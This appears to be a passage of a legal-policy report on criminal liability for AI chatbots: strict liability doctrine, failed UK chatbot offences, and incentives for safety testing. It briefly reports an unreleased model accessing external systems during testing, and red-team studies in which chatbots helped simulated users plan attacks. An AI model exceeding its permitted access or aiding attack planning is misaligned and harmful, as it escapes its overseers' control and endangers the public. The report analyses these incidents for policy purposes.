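Suppose a dairy sells a bottle of milk with a splinter of glass in it. If the offence is one of negligence, prosecutors must prove that the dairy was careless, perhaps by showing that nobody inspected the bottles. Under strict liability, they need only prove that the milk contained glass, though the dairy may have a defence if it proves that it took due care. Under absolute liability, the dairy is guilty even if it took due care. English lawyers often call both kinds of liability "strict". In *R v City of Sault Ste Marie* (1978), about a city whose waste contractor had polluted a creek, the Supreme Court of Canada held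 that regulatory offences should normally allow a defence of due care.

The forum proposal that calls itself no-fault fits none of these descriptions, because it depends on what the AI system intended.

### When courts presume fault

Because few statutes contain the words "strict liability", a court often has to decide whether Parliament left out a word such as "knowingly" on purpose.

Stephanie Sweet let rooms in a farmhouse she seldom visited. Her tenants smoked cannabis there without her knowledge, and magistrates convicted her of being concerned in the management of premises used for that purpose. In *Sweet v Parsley* (1969), the House of Lords quashed the conviction. Lord Reid reasoned that when a statute doesn't mention fault, courts should presume that Parliament did not intend to make criminals of people who had done nothing blameworthy.

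In *Gammon v Attorney-General of Hong Kong* (1984), the Privy Council explained when courts may set aside the presumption that an offence requires a guilty mind. The presumption is particularly strong for offences that are "truly criminal", and only clear words or a necessary implication can displace it. The statute must also deal with a matter of social concern, such as public safety, and strict liability must promote its purpose by making people more vigilant. The defendants were builders who had departed from approved plans. Although the offence carried up to three years in prison, the Privy Council held that prosecutors need not prove the builders knew the change was material.

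The requirement that strict liability encourage vigilance can protect a defendant who could have done nothing differently. In *Lim Chin Aik v The Queen* (1963), the Privy Council quashed the conviction of a man who had stayed in Singapore in breach of an order that nobody had published or shown to him, because punishing him could not have made anyone more careful.

American courts draw a similar line. Joseph Morissette collected spent bomb casings from an Air Force range in Michigan, sold the metal for an $84 profit, and said he had thought the casings were abandoned. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), the Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the trial judge had not let the jury consider that belief. Justice Robert Jackson distinguished old crimes such as theft, which require intent even if the statute omits it, from "public welfare offenses" in areas like food, drugs and traffic.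 These offences usually carry small penalties and little stigma.

An offence of supplying a dangerous chatbot would be hard to classify as either regulatory or "truly criminal". It would regulate a product to protect the public, and a developer can do a good deal to make the product safer. But few subjects are closer to "truly criminal" than helping someone plan an attack. A legislature that wanted strict liability for this offence would be wise to say so in the statute.

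### Executives who did not know

American food and drug law extends strict liability to individual executives. Joseph Dotterweich ran a Buffalo company that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. When some were found to be adulterated or misbranded, a jury couldn't agree on a verdict for the company but convicted Dotterweich. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). The Court reasoned that Congress had preferred to put the hardship on people who could at least find out about the danger than on a public that could not protect itself.

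*United States v. Park* (1975) concerned John Park, the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse and wrote to Park about them. He left the matter to subordinates, and the inspectors found rodents again a few months later. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction and $250 fine. Under the ruling, an executive is guilty if their position gave them the authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation and they failed to do so. They can be acquitted if they were powerless to prevent it.

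The penalties are sometimes heavier. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month jail sentences for a father and son, Austin and Peter DeCoster, whose company had sold eggs contaminated with salmonella. They had pleaded guilty without admitting that they knew of the contamination.

The reasoning in *Park* fits AI companies fairly well, because their executives can order tests and delay launches while users can do neither. But it works best when a determined executive could eliminate the violation. Acme could get rid of its rats, whereas no developer knows how to eliminate all of a general-purpose chatbot's harmful outputs. An executive might argue that they were powerless to prevent any particular output, and prosecutors would reply that the executive could have refused to release the chatbot.

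### Baroness Kidron's chatbot offences

The nearest any legislature has come to strict liability for chatbots, at least in the UK, was in the spring of 2026. On 18 March the House of Lords voted to add a set of new offences to the Crime and Policing Bill, as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *Creation of criminal offense for unsafe AI chatbots gets UK lawmakers' backing*. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who campaigns on children's safety online, had proposed them. The text, in UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill*, would have made it an offence:

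- to create, supply or otherwise make available an AI chatbot that produces language promoting terrorist offences or real-world violence, tactics or target selection for either, or content that threatens national security or encourages activity that threatens public safety;
- to create, supply or make available a chatbot that has not been risk assessed for such content, even if it never produces any;
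- for a provider that has identified such a risk, not to take steps to mitigate or manage it before releasing the chatbot to the public;
- to create, supply or make available a chatbot that produces illegal content, as the Online Safety Act 2023 defines it, or that shows users under 18 various other kinds of content, such as content designed to keep them talking by coercion;
- to fail to assess suitably, or to manage effectively, the risks of a chatbot that produces content of the kinds in the previous item.

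Each offence carried up to five years in prison. If a company committed one, a director or manager who had consented to or connived in it would also be guilty.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who supported the amendments, called them "strict offences" in the debate of 16 April, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). They were not absolute, because a defendant could escape conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable steps to avoid the offence, including a written assessment of how likely the chatbot was to produce the content, and had given users an accessible way to report such content. Separate defences covered criminal investigations, Ofcom's work and testing. The reasonable steps defence makes it unlikely that a court would have read a requirement of knowledge into the main offences, since a company would hardly need the defence if the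 prosecution had to prove that it knew about the content.

The definition of illegal content would have partly restored the fault requirement. Under the 2023 Act, words or images are generally illegal content if using, possessing or publishing them amounts to a listed offence. Possessing an abuse image can be an offence whoever made it, so a chatbot that produced one would be covered. But a threat requires intention or recklessness, so if nobody at the company had either, the chatbot's threat would arguably not be illegal content. The offence concerning violence avoided this problem by describing the content directly, but the descriptions were imprecise. "Tactics" for real-world violence might include a historian's question about ambushes, and it is unclear how a jury would interpret content that "threatens national security".

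The drafting also had at least one plain mistake. A companion chatbot's risk assessment counted as suitable only if it ensured that the chatbot used language suggesting that its relationship with the user should exclude others, presumably the opposite of what Kidron wanted. Kidron offered to improve the text with the Government, and such mistakes are easy to correct, but they matter more when the penalty is prison.

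### The arguments in Parliament

Kidron argued on 18 March that a child harmed by a chatbot has no recourse. According to Parallel Parliament's transcript, she said the police do not recognise a chatbot as a person, so they have no perpetrator to pursue, and the regulator has no duty to deal with individual complaints. She described the death of Sewell Setzer, an American boy whose parents say a companion chatbot encouraged him to kill himself. She also cited tests by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which eight out of ten chatbots would help users plan shootings.

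Lord Davies of Gower, for the Conservatives, sympathised with the aim but asked who would go to prison. He listed the engineer who built the chatbot, the employee who pressed "publish", the managers, the investors and the chief executive, and asked whether Apple would be liable for carrying the chatbot in its App Store, according to Parallel Parliament's record of his speech. The provision on consent and connivance settles the question for directors and managers, but not for the engineer, who has "created" a chatbot in the ordinary sense of the word. Apple makes apps available, so it might have needed a written risk assessment for every chatbot in its store. Parliament could have solved both problems by limiting the offences to companies that control how a chatbot behaves.

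The Government preferred regulation. In the Commons on 14 April, the policing minister, Sarah Jones, said that it was "a more effective and proportionate tool than the criminal law" for chatbots (Westminster Brief, *Crime and Policing Bill*, 2026). Her two main reasons were that the Online Safety Act applies to companies abroad and that the Government's plan would cover services outside Kidron's definition of a chatbot, such as image generators and talking toys.

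The point about foreign companies is weaker than it sounds. An American developer that offers a chatbot to people in Britain is arguably making it available in Britain, and Parliament can extend a criminal offence to conduct overseas. Collecting evidence from a foreign company and bringing its executives to court would be hard, but fining it can be hard too. The point about scope was fair, but it also applied to the Government's plan, which covered only illegal content, whereas Kidron's also dealt with manipulative design aimed at children.

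The Government planned to let ministers amend the Online Safety Act. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) explains that the Act doesn't cover chatbots that answer only from their underlying model and don't let users share content. The new section 216A lets ministers fill this gap by regulations to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content, or from the use of AI to commit or facilitate the most serious listed offences. Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws* notes that companies that breach the Act face penalties of up to 10% of their global revenue.

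Critics thought the power was too broad. Davies called it "the Henry VIII power to end all Henry VIII powers", using lawyers' term for a provision that lets ministers rewrite an Act of Parliament. He warned that a later government could use it to remove all regulation of AI. Clement-Jones said that a bot does not intend harm, "but it can be designed to cause it", and he wanted ministers to promise that the regulations would remove any need to prove human intent for AI-generated content.

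### What happened to the amendments

The Commons rejected the offences on 14 April. Two days later Kidron asked the Lords to insist on them and lost by 121 votes to 115, according to UK Parliament's record of the division. The Bill became law on 29 April without them. The law firm Wiggin's summary of the Act, *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots*, wrongly lists the chatbot offence among the provisions that passed.

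Instead of the offences, the Government offered a requirement that the Secretary of State report to Parliament by 31 December 2026 on progress towards regulations under section 216A, unless a draft is ready before then. The Secretary of State could meet this requirement by reporting little progress. Kidron called the offer "process not action", according to Parallel Parliament's transcript of the final exchange.

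Kidron lost by six votes, but a win would only have sent the offences back to the Commons, where the Government had a large majority. The narrow margin therefore doesn't show that Parliament almost adopted strict liability.

### The offence of making an abuse-image generator

The same Act did create an offence for AI tools that produce child abuse images. Section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool for producing such images or helping someone produce them. The tool can be a program, an electronic file or an online service. According to the Government's factsheet, the offence is aimed at AI models that someone has optimised to create abuse images. Someone who trains a public image model further on abuse images adapts it for that use, and anyone who sells access to the result through a website supplies it.

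The section doesn't use the word "intends" or "knows" when it describes making a generator. Prosecutors would probably still have to prove the maker's purpose, because it is hard to see how anyone could make a tool *for* a use without having that use in mind, and the presumption of fault supports the same reading. A supplier's purpose matters less, because once prosecutors have proved that the tool is a generator of this kind, the supplier is guilty unless it proves that it did not know this and had no cause to suspect it. This is close to negligence with a reverse burden. Internet companies that only store a user's files have more protection, provided they did not know what the files were and act promptly once they do.

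| | Kidron's offences of supplying a chatbot that produces listed content | Section 72 |
|---|---|---|
| Fault that prosecutors must prove | None | Probably purpose, for making or adapting a generator; none about the supplier's own knowledge, for supplying one |
| Main defence | Reasonable steps, a written risk assessment and a way to report content | For possession or supply, no knowledge and no cause to suspect |
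| A general-purpose chatbot returns one abuse image by accident | Covered, subject to the defence | Not covered |
| Maximum sentence | Five years | Five years |
| Outcome | Rejected | Enacted |

Section 99 of the Act, *Purported intimate image generators*, takes the same approach to "nudification" tools, which make fake sexual images of real people.

Kidron and three other peers tried to fill a gap in section 72 by proposing that providers of general-purpose models also have to assess the risk of users making abuse images with them. According to the UK Parliament's list of amendments for that stage, a provider would have had two working days to report a risk to Ofcom or the National Crime Agency, and fourteen days to agree how to reduce it. The enacted section contains no such duty.

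Parliament's choice is easier to defend for abuse-image generators than it would be for chatbots in general. A tool built to make abuse images has no lawful use worth protecting, so the public loses nothing if it is banned. The offence did not come into force when the Act passed, and the official text still marked it as prospective in late August 2026.

### A thousand offences a week

Imagine a chatbot service with a billion conversations a week that produces an unlawful output in one conversation per million. That is an extremely low error rate by the standards of most human work. Yet if each unlawful output were an offence, the company would commit

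$$1{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 1{,}000$$

offences a week, or about one every ten minutes. Making the chatbot ten times safer would still leave 100.

The total number of offences is also a poor measure of how dangerous the product is. A start-up with a million conversations a week and an error rate of one in 10,000 would commit 100 offences a week. That is a tenth of the larger company's total, even though the start-up's chatbot is a hundred times more likely to go wrong in any one conversation.

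Prosecutorial discretion would reduce the number of charges but not the number of offences. English prosecutors must consider whether a prosecution is in the public interest, and they might charge the company twice a year, after the worst outputs. The other 52,000 or so offences would still be crimes. Discretion works tolerably well for speeding, where drivers can choose to obey the limit, but a company in this position has no lawful way to operate, and officials who dislike it for some other reason always have a charge available.

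A threshold could completely change the number of offences. If the offence applied only to systems with more than ten unlawful outputs per million conversations, the company would commit none, but if the limit were one in two million, it would exceed the limit every week. Legislators would have to publicly defend the figure they chose. A permitted error rate might be acceptable for bad advice about locks, but few politicians would want to announce one for abuse images.

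Someone would also have to measure the rate. A tester who checks three million randomly chosen conversations and finds nothing unlawful can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in a million. Software could do most of the checking, but it makes mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 10,000, it would flag about 100,000 harmless ones a week, and people would have to separate those from the 1,000 unlawful ones. The result would depend heavily on what those people considered unlawful.

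A due diligence defence tends to succeed or fail for nearly all the outputs together. Most of the 1,000 outputs come from the same model with the same filters, so if the company's precautions were reasonable for one, they were probably reasonable for nearly all. The exceptions would be outputs with a separate cause. If 50 of the outputs came from a fault that users had been reporting for a month, the company might have a defence to every charge except those 50. That result seems about right, and it directs attention to the failures the company could have fixed.

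Kidron's main offences punished supplying a chatbot that produces listed content, so they would not have produced 1,000 crimes a week. A court could treat a month of unlawful outputs as evidence of one continuing offence. But the threshold for liability would be much lower. At one unlawful output every ten minutes, the company would need its defence within the first morning. In practice, nearly every large developer would be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable steps, and the case would depend on the quality of its precautions, as it would under Slabe's offence.

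### Free speech in the United States

American constitutional law limits strict liability for words and pictures. A Los Angeles ordinance made it a crime for a bookseller to keep an obscene book in the shop, even if the bookseller did not know what was in it. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court reversed Eleazar Smith's conviction under the ordinance. Justice William Brennan reasoned that booksellers under such a law would stock only the books they had inspected, so the public would lose access to lawful books as well as obscene ones. He accepted that a state could hold food sellers strictly liable, because the Constitution does not protect impure food.

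A developer can't read its chatbot's answers before they exist, but unlike a bookseller, it can filter all of them. The filter would have a similar effect on lawful speech. If it stopped 99% of unlawful outputs and wrongly blocked 1% of lawful conversations, it would reduce the company's 1,000 offences a week to 10 but block about ten million lawful conversations each week. Many of those would be with novelists, nurses and people asking for help. A company facing absolute liability might well use the filter anyway.

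*Smith* applies only if a chatbot's output is protected speech. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in 2023 that it generally is, because even though a program has no rights, its users have a right to receive information and its developers may be speaking through it. Peter Salib replied in 2024 that the output is nobody's speech, because no person chose it or meant to say it. In the lawsuit that Setzer's mother brought against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined in May 2025 to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's words were speech. The companies later agreed to settle, so no higher court decided the question in that case.

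I think the analysis has to go beyond users' rights, because some categories of speech, such as true threats and child abuse images, are unprotected. But the Supreme Court requires some proof of fault even for those categories. *Counterman* requires recklessness for threats, and in *New York v. Ferber* (1982), which allowed states to ban child abuse images, the Court said that a conviction still requires some guilty knowledge. The purpose is to protect similar speech that is lawful. If outputs are speech, an American version of Kidron's offences would probably be unconstitutional for much of its list, and its ban on "promoting" violence would also cover advocacy that the First Amendment protects. A defence of reasonable steps might not save it, since that amounts to a negligence standard with the burden of proof on the speaker. If outputs are more like contaminated food, *Dotterweich* is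 the better guide and a legislature has much more freedom.

### A British speech offence without intent

English law is more willing to punish speech without intent. Under the "strict liability rule" in the Contempt of Court Act 1981, a publisher can be guilty of contempt for publishing something that creates a substantial risk of serious prejudice to active legal proceedings, even if it didn't intend to interfere with them. In 2011 the High Court applied the rule to the publishers of the *Daily Mail* and *The Sun*, whose websites had shown pictures of a defendant posing with a gun while he was on trial for murder. The pictures appeared by mistake, and there was no evidence that any juror had seen them, but the court fined each publisher £15,000.

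Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression but allows necessary and proportionate restrictions, including those that protect the courts. Several limits help the contempt rule meet this test. It applies only while proceedings are active and only to publications addressed to the public or a section of it. A publisher has a defence if it proves it took all reasonable care and had no reason to suspect proceedings were active. Other provisions protect fair reports of trials and good-faith discussion of public affairs, and private individuals cannot start a case under the rule without the Attorney General's consent.

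The contempt rule is a useful precedent for a narrow offence, but Kidron's list covered most of the criminal law and applied at all times. An editor can also keep a list of current trials and check a story against it before publication, whereas a developer has no comparable list of dangerous conversations. If Parliament wanted strict liability for chatbots, a rule limited to a few easily recognised kinds of output, such as abuse images, would be easier to justify than one covering anything that "encourages activity which threatens public safety".

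### The launch case under strict liability

In the launch case, the assistant gave tactical advice to a user who then killed someone. If producing such advice were an absolute offence, the conversation log would be enough to convict the company. Prosecutors would not need to combine what the evaluator, the reviewer and the product manager knew. The offence would not require a death, so the company could not rely on the killer's free choice to avoid liability. But the careful competitor would be guilty too, as it could be under pure attribution.

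Making the death itself a strict liability crime would be harder in England. In *R v Hughes* (2013), Hughes was driving faultlessly but without insurance when a man who had taken heroin swerved into his van and died. Parliament had made it an offence to cause death by driving while uninsured, but the Supreme Court held that Hughes had not caused the death, because nothing about the way he drove had contributed to it. A court might similarly look for something wrong with the launch before holding that the company had caused a death.

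Under Kidron's offence concerning violence, the advice would count as "tactics" and the company would have to prove its defence. The evaluator's test results might form part of a written risk assessment. The company would find it harder to prove that it took reasonable steps, because it launched without its filter and the person who approved the launch never saw the failure rate. A jury would probably convict. The competitor had finished its filter and shown its executives the results, so it would have a good chance of acquittal if users could also report bad answers easily.

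Conviction for the separate offence of releasing a chatbot after identifying a risk would be less certain, even though the offence seems to describe the case exactly. It applies where "a provider" has identified the risk, and in this company only an evaluator had. Prosecutors would have to persuade a court to attribute the evaluator's finding to the company, which strict liability was supposed to make unnecessary. The company could also argue that it had taken some steps, since the offence does not require them to be effective.

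The senior vice-president would probably not be liable under Kidron's amendments, because an executive who never saw the failure rate can hardly have consented to the offence or connived in it. If a legislature adopted the rule in *Park* instead, that ignorance would be no defence, because the senior vice-president had the authority to delay the launch until the filter was ready and did not use it.

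## What each rule would require of a developer's safety work

An executive has good reason to ask for test results before approving a launch if prosecutors could convict them under *Park*, but may be safer not asking if they can be guilty only of knowingly taking a risk. The choice of rule similarly affects everyone else involved in safety work, from risk assessors to record keepers.

In the table, attribution means convicting the company through a guilty employee. Failure to prevent means an offence like Slabe's rather than the existing British offences, which don't cover most unlawful outputs. Strict liability means an offence with no defence of due care.

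| Stage | Attribution | Aggregation | Failure to prevent | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Matters if it makes someone with authority aware of a risk | Adds to what the company knows, whoever wrote it | Justifies the choice of precautions | Helps only to find faults worth fixing |
| Testing before release | Proves what the people who read the results knew | Proves knowledge even if the results go no further | Shows care if the company acts on the results | Helps only if it leads to fewer bad outputs |
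| Decision to release | The approver needs a good reason for any known risk | The approver needs to hear from every team | The company needs sensible, documented reasons | The company must expect to afford the fines |
| Monitoring in use | A reviewer may learn of a particular crime | Separate warnings may add up to knowledge | Must be proportionate to the danger | Helps only if it stops outputs |
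| Escalation of warnings | Puts the facts before someone who can act, and who can then be guilty | Decides whether anyone can use what the company already knows | Needs a clear route and deadlines | Helps only if someone acts in time |
| Response to incidents | Ignoring one incident makes the next look reckless | Past incidents become part of what the company knows | The company must show that it fixed the cause | Cannot undo the offence |
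| Records | Evidence for or against particular people | The facts that prosecutors add together | The main evidence for the defence | Hardly affect guilt, but may affect the fine |

Diamantis and the forum proposal would attribute the AI system's own conduct to the company. For the company's safety staff, this would be much like strict liability, because their precautions would not prevent a conviction if the system had the required intention.

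### How the demands differ

Aggregation makes it crucial that teams share information. If an evaluator saves her results in a folder that the launch team never opens, the company may count as knowing the failure rate even though nobody who could delay the launch has seen it. The company's best protection is to forbid any launch until each team has reported what it knows. But a large developer may have hundreds of test reports for one model, and an executive who receives them all probably won't read them. Somebody has to select the important findings and explain why they left out the rest.

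Under a failure-to-prevent offence, the company has to persuade a jury that its procedures were sensible for the risks it faced. It doesn't have to show that every fact reached every decision-maker. A developer could reasonably test its model's advice about bombs far more thoroughly than its advice about parking fines. A small business that builds a recipe assistant on someone else's model could reasonably rely on that developer's tests and check only its own changes. The company needs written records of its decisions because jurors will hear the case years later, when staff may have left or forgotten their reasons.

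Under strict liability, a developer's liability depends only on how many unlawful outputs its system produces. If two developers' assistants each produce 30 unlawful answers a year, the developers commit the same number of offences, even if one has a large safety department and the other has a good filter and no paperwork. Each company is free to use whatever safety measures work best, but it gets no credit for work that doesn't reduce the number of unlawful outputs, however valuable that work is to the public.

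The clearest example is a warning about a particular user. Before a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, OpenAI's staff flagged the suspect's use of ChatGPT as linked to potential violence. According to beSpacific's *Killer Apps*, the company banned the account but did not alert the police, and months later the user allegedly killed eight people. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* adds that the company's safety team had recommended contacting the police.

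Attribution would probably not make such a company guilty for staying silent, because there is usually no legal duty to report a stranger's plans. Aggregation would add little if the reviewers and managers already knew the same facts. Under a failure-to-prevent offence, jurors could ask who decided not to call the police, by what standard, and whether a ban was enough. Under strict liability for outputs, banning the account would help the company, because the chatbot could produce nothing more for that user. Calling the police might save lives but would not change the number of the company's offences.

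If a rule encouraged companies to report every flagged account, and only one in a hundred belonged to someone planning an attack, the police would receive 99 false alarms for every real one. Reasonable procedures would need a threshold for deciding which flagged accounts to report.

### Standards for reasonable procedures

The UK guidance on fraud and bribery sets out six principles, but it doesn't specify how many test conversations are enough for a developer to run or what failure rate is too high. Some newer standards for AI developers are more specific, but they mostly concern disasters much larger than a single killing.

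The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers the most capable models. A developer that signs it must identify systemic risks, decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, test the model, and send the regulator a report justifying the model's release. It must also make particular people responsible for managing the risks, report serious incidents (within ten days if someone has died), and keep its documentation for at least ten years.

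Every signatory to the code must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. An appendix also mentions illegal content, including child abuse images, for consideration, but a developer must put it through the full process only if the risk is serious and widespread enough to count as systemic.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and to summarise their assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must normally report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and may not retaliate against employees who report serious dangers. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation.

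A catastrophic risk under SB 53 is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a kind the statute lists, such as a model acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. California law therefore already compares a model's conduct with a human's. But a chatbot that advises a lone gunman is outside this definition, because he does the killing himself and will probably kill fewer than 50 people.

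OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company's practices fit the California statute's requirements on catastrophic risks and EU law's requirements on systemic risks. It does not cover unlawful content in general. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks concentrate on similarly extreme dangers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) describes who decides on a release. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The company in the launch case had no such process for reviewing its test results. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that its safety rules were outdated and that it was rewriting them.

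According to eWeek, OpenAI said it was tightening the isolation, network access and permissions of its research systems after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cybersecurity testing. These changes are meant to keep models under control, not to prevent unlawful content in a chatbot's answers.

A safety case, an argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use, would have suited the launch company better. Whoever wrote it would have had to claim that the assistant would not give useful advice about attacks and cite the evaluator's 0.3% failure rate as evidence. The missing filter would have been an obvious gap. But safety cases can become a formality. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, an official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had already assumed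 the aircraft was safe. A safety case like that might hurt the company more with jurors than having none.

Standards for unlawful content exist mainly in online safety law. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, a service within its scope must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate measures against it, give users a way to complain, and keep written records. MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) notes that AI chatbots are set to come under these rules. The Act's priority offences include terrorism, child abuse images, threats to kill and assisting suicide, so the Act is much closer to the subject of this report than a rule with a threshold of 50 casualties.

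Parliament has also created one offence for which the maker of an AI tool can use its precautions as a defence. Section 99 of the Crime and Policing Act, in force since 29 June 2026, covers tools that create fake intimate images. A person is guilty if a reasonable observer would consider that they made or supplied the tool for that use, unless they prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent its use without the consent of the person shown. The defence is demanding because missing one reasonable step could defeat it. A general-purpose image model would usually fall outside the offence, because most people would not consider it a tool for making such images.

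Complying with every published standard would not guarantee an acquittal under a failure-to-prevent offence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American civil case, two tugboats without working radios lost the barges they were towing in a storm. Few tugs carried reliable radios then, but the court held that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a useful precaution. Prosecutors could make the same argument against developers who test thoroughly for help with biological weapons but barely test for advice to a gunman.

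### How often chatbots help people plan attacks

The invented assistant fails in 0.3% of test conversations about attacks. Published tests of real chatbots have found much higher rates.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN tested ten popular chatbots in November and December 2025. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, researchers opened accounts as 13-year-old boys and worked through 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings. They gave each chatbot clues about the user's motives, then asked about targets and weapons. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped in all of its responses and Meta AI in 97%. Only Anthropic's Claude consistently discouraged the user,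 doing so in 76% of its responses.

Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* calls the findings limited in scope and statistical rigour. Desmarais (2026) reports more than 700 responses in total, or roughly 70 per chatbot. That is enough to distinguish a chatbot that nearly always helps from one that usually refuses, but far too few to measure a failure rate such as 0.3%, because a chatbot with that rate would have about an 81% chance of producing no failures in 70 responses. Models also change quickly, and Google and OpenAI responded to the findings by pointing to newer models with better safeguards, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*.

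Tech Against Terrorism (2026), an organisation that works to stop terrorists using the internet, launched a larger test on 1 July 2026. Deutscher Präventionstag's *Extremist exploitation of AI is no longer hypothetical* (2026) reports that the test used 27 models and almost 2,500 prompts. Each prompt was sent on its own. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that almost a third of the responses gave meaningful help with preparing terrorist activity. The test can't show whether a model would comply after an hour of persuasion, so it may underestimate what a patient user could get.

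The testers deliberately posed as dangerous users, so neither figure measures how often ordinary conversations go wrong. But such users are the right group for studying how a chatbot responds when someone planning an attack asks for help. A developer whose assistant helps them a third of the time can't plausibly call each case a freak event.

Publication also affects what prosecutors can prove. If a campaign group publishes a company's failure rate and reporters ask the company to comment, senior people will probably learn of it even if their own evaluators' reports never reach them. Prosecutors trying to prove recklessness would then have less need to combine what different employees knew. The large differences between chatbots would also matter under a failure-to-prevent offence, since a company would struggle to argue that nothing could be done if a competitor's chatbot usually discouraged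 the same user. Jurors would also need to know how often the competitor's chatbot refuses harmless requests, because otherwise the comparison could be unfair to the defendant.

### The incentive to look for problems

In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997), law professors Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman explain how corporate liability can discourage a company from looking for wrongdoing. They consider a securities firm that could record its brokers' telephone calls to catch fraud. Recording deters some fraud, but it also produces evidence of the fraud that still happens, for which the firm is liable.

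In one example, if a firm doesn't monitor its employees, five of them commit wrongs, each with a one-in-five chance of being detected, so the firm can expect to pay one fine. If it monitors them, only three commit wrongs, but the chance of detection rises to one in two, so the firm can expect to pay one and a half fines. Monitoring makes the public safer but leaves the firm worse off. A bigger fine doesn't help, because it raises the expected cost of both choices by the same proportion.

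Arlen and Kraakman distinguish policing measures, such as recording calls, from preventive measures, which reduce wrongdoing without making the firm more likely to be punished. They think strict liability works badly for policing measures but well for preventive ones, because a company that pays for all the harm will look for the cheapest way to reduce it, and it knows its own business better than a court does.

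Testing a chatbot is preventive if engineers find a fault and fix it, but it resembles policing if the results later help to convict the company. An AI example therefore has to separate the chance that someone discovers an unlawful output from the chance that a court then convicts the company.

Suppose a developer's chatbot produces ten serious unlawful outputs a year. Testing would cost £3 million a year and reduce them to six. One output in five comes to light either way, and each conviction costs £10 million. The expected fines are

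$$N \times d \times c \times F$$

where $N$ is the number of outputs, $d$ is the share that come to light, $c$ is the chance of conviction for one that does, and $F$ is the fine. The values of $c$ below are invented, but the direction in which testing changes them follows from what prosecutors must prove under each rule.

- **Attribution through an employee:** prosecutors seldom find anyone who knew of the risk if nobody tested, so testing raises $c$ from 10% to 50%. Expected fines rise from £2 million to £6 million, and the total cost with testing is £9 million.
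- **Aggregation:** testing raises $c$ from 20% to 80%, because prosecutors can combine the results with what other employees knew. Expected fines rise from £4 million to £9.6 million, and the total cost with testing is £12.6 million.
- **Attribution of the AI system's conduct:** $c$ is 50% either way, because it depends on what the system intended. Expected fines fall from £10 million to £6 million, so with testing the company pays £9 million in total and saves £1 million.
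- **Failure to prevent:** a company that never tested has little to show a jury, so testing reduces $c$ from 90% to 20%. Expected fines fall from £18 million to £2.4 million, and the total cost with testing is £5.4 million.
- **Strict liability with no defence:** $c$ is 100% either way. Expected fines fall from £20 million to £12 million, and the total cost with testing is £15 million.

If a conviction depends on what employees knew, a company that cares only about money will not test, and the public will suffer four additional serious unlawful outputs a year. This supports the reply in the forum discussion of *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* that liability without fault removes a company's reason to stay ignorant.

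But Arlen and Kraakman's warning applies if the company also monitors its users' conversations and reports what it finds. Suppose monitoring and reporting cost nothing extra but raise the share of unlawful outputs that are detected from one in five to one in two. Under strict liability, six outputs now lead to three convictions, and the company pays £33 million in total, compared with £20 million if it had done nothing. Strict liability therefore gives the company a reason to test before release but also a reason not to monitor afterwards.

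The failure-to-prevent offence avoids this problem in the example, since the company pays £9 million in total if it tests, monitors and reports, and £18 million if it does none of these. But this depends on juries accepting the defence. If they convicted careful companies in more than half of the cases that came to light, looking for problems would again cost more than ignoring them.

Arlen and Kraakman would instead keep a company liable but greatly reduce the penalty if it monitored, investigated and reported wrongdoing. In the example, the fine for such a company would have to fall from £10 million to less than about £5.7 million. Arlen (2012) argues in *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* that the federal sentencing guidelines reduce penalties too little, especially for large firms whose managers were involved in the crime. Since 1999, prosecutors have given companies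 a stronger incentive by often declining to seek convictions of those that police themselves and cooperate.

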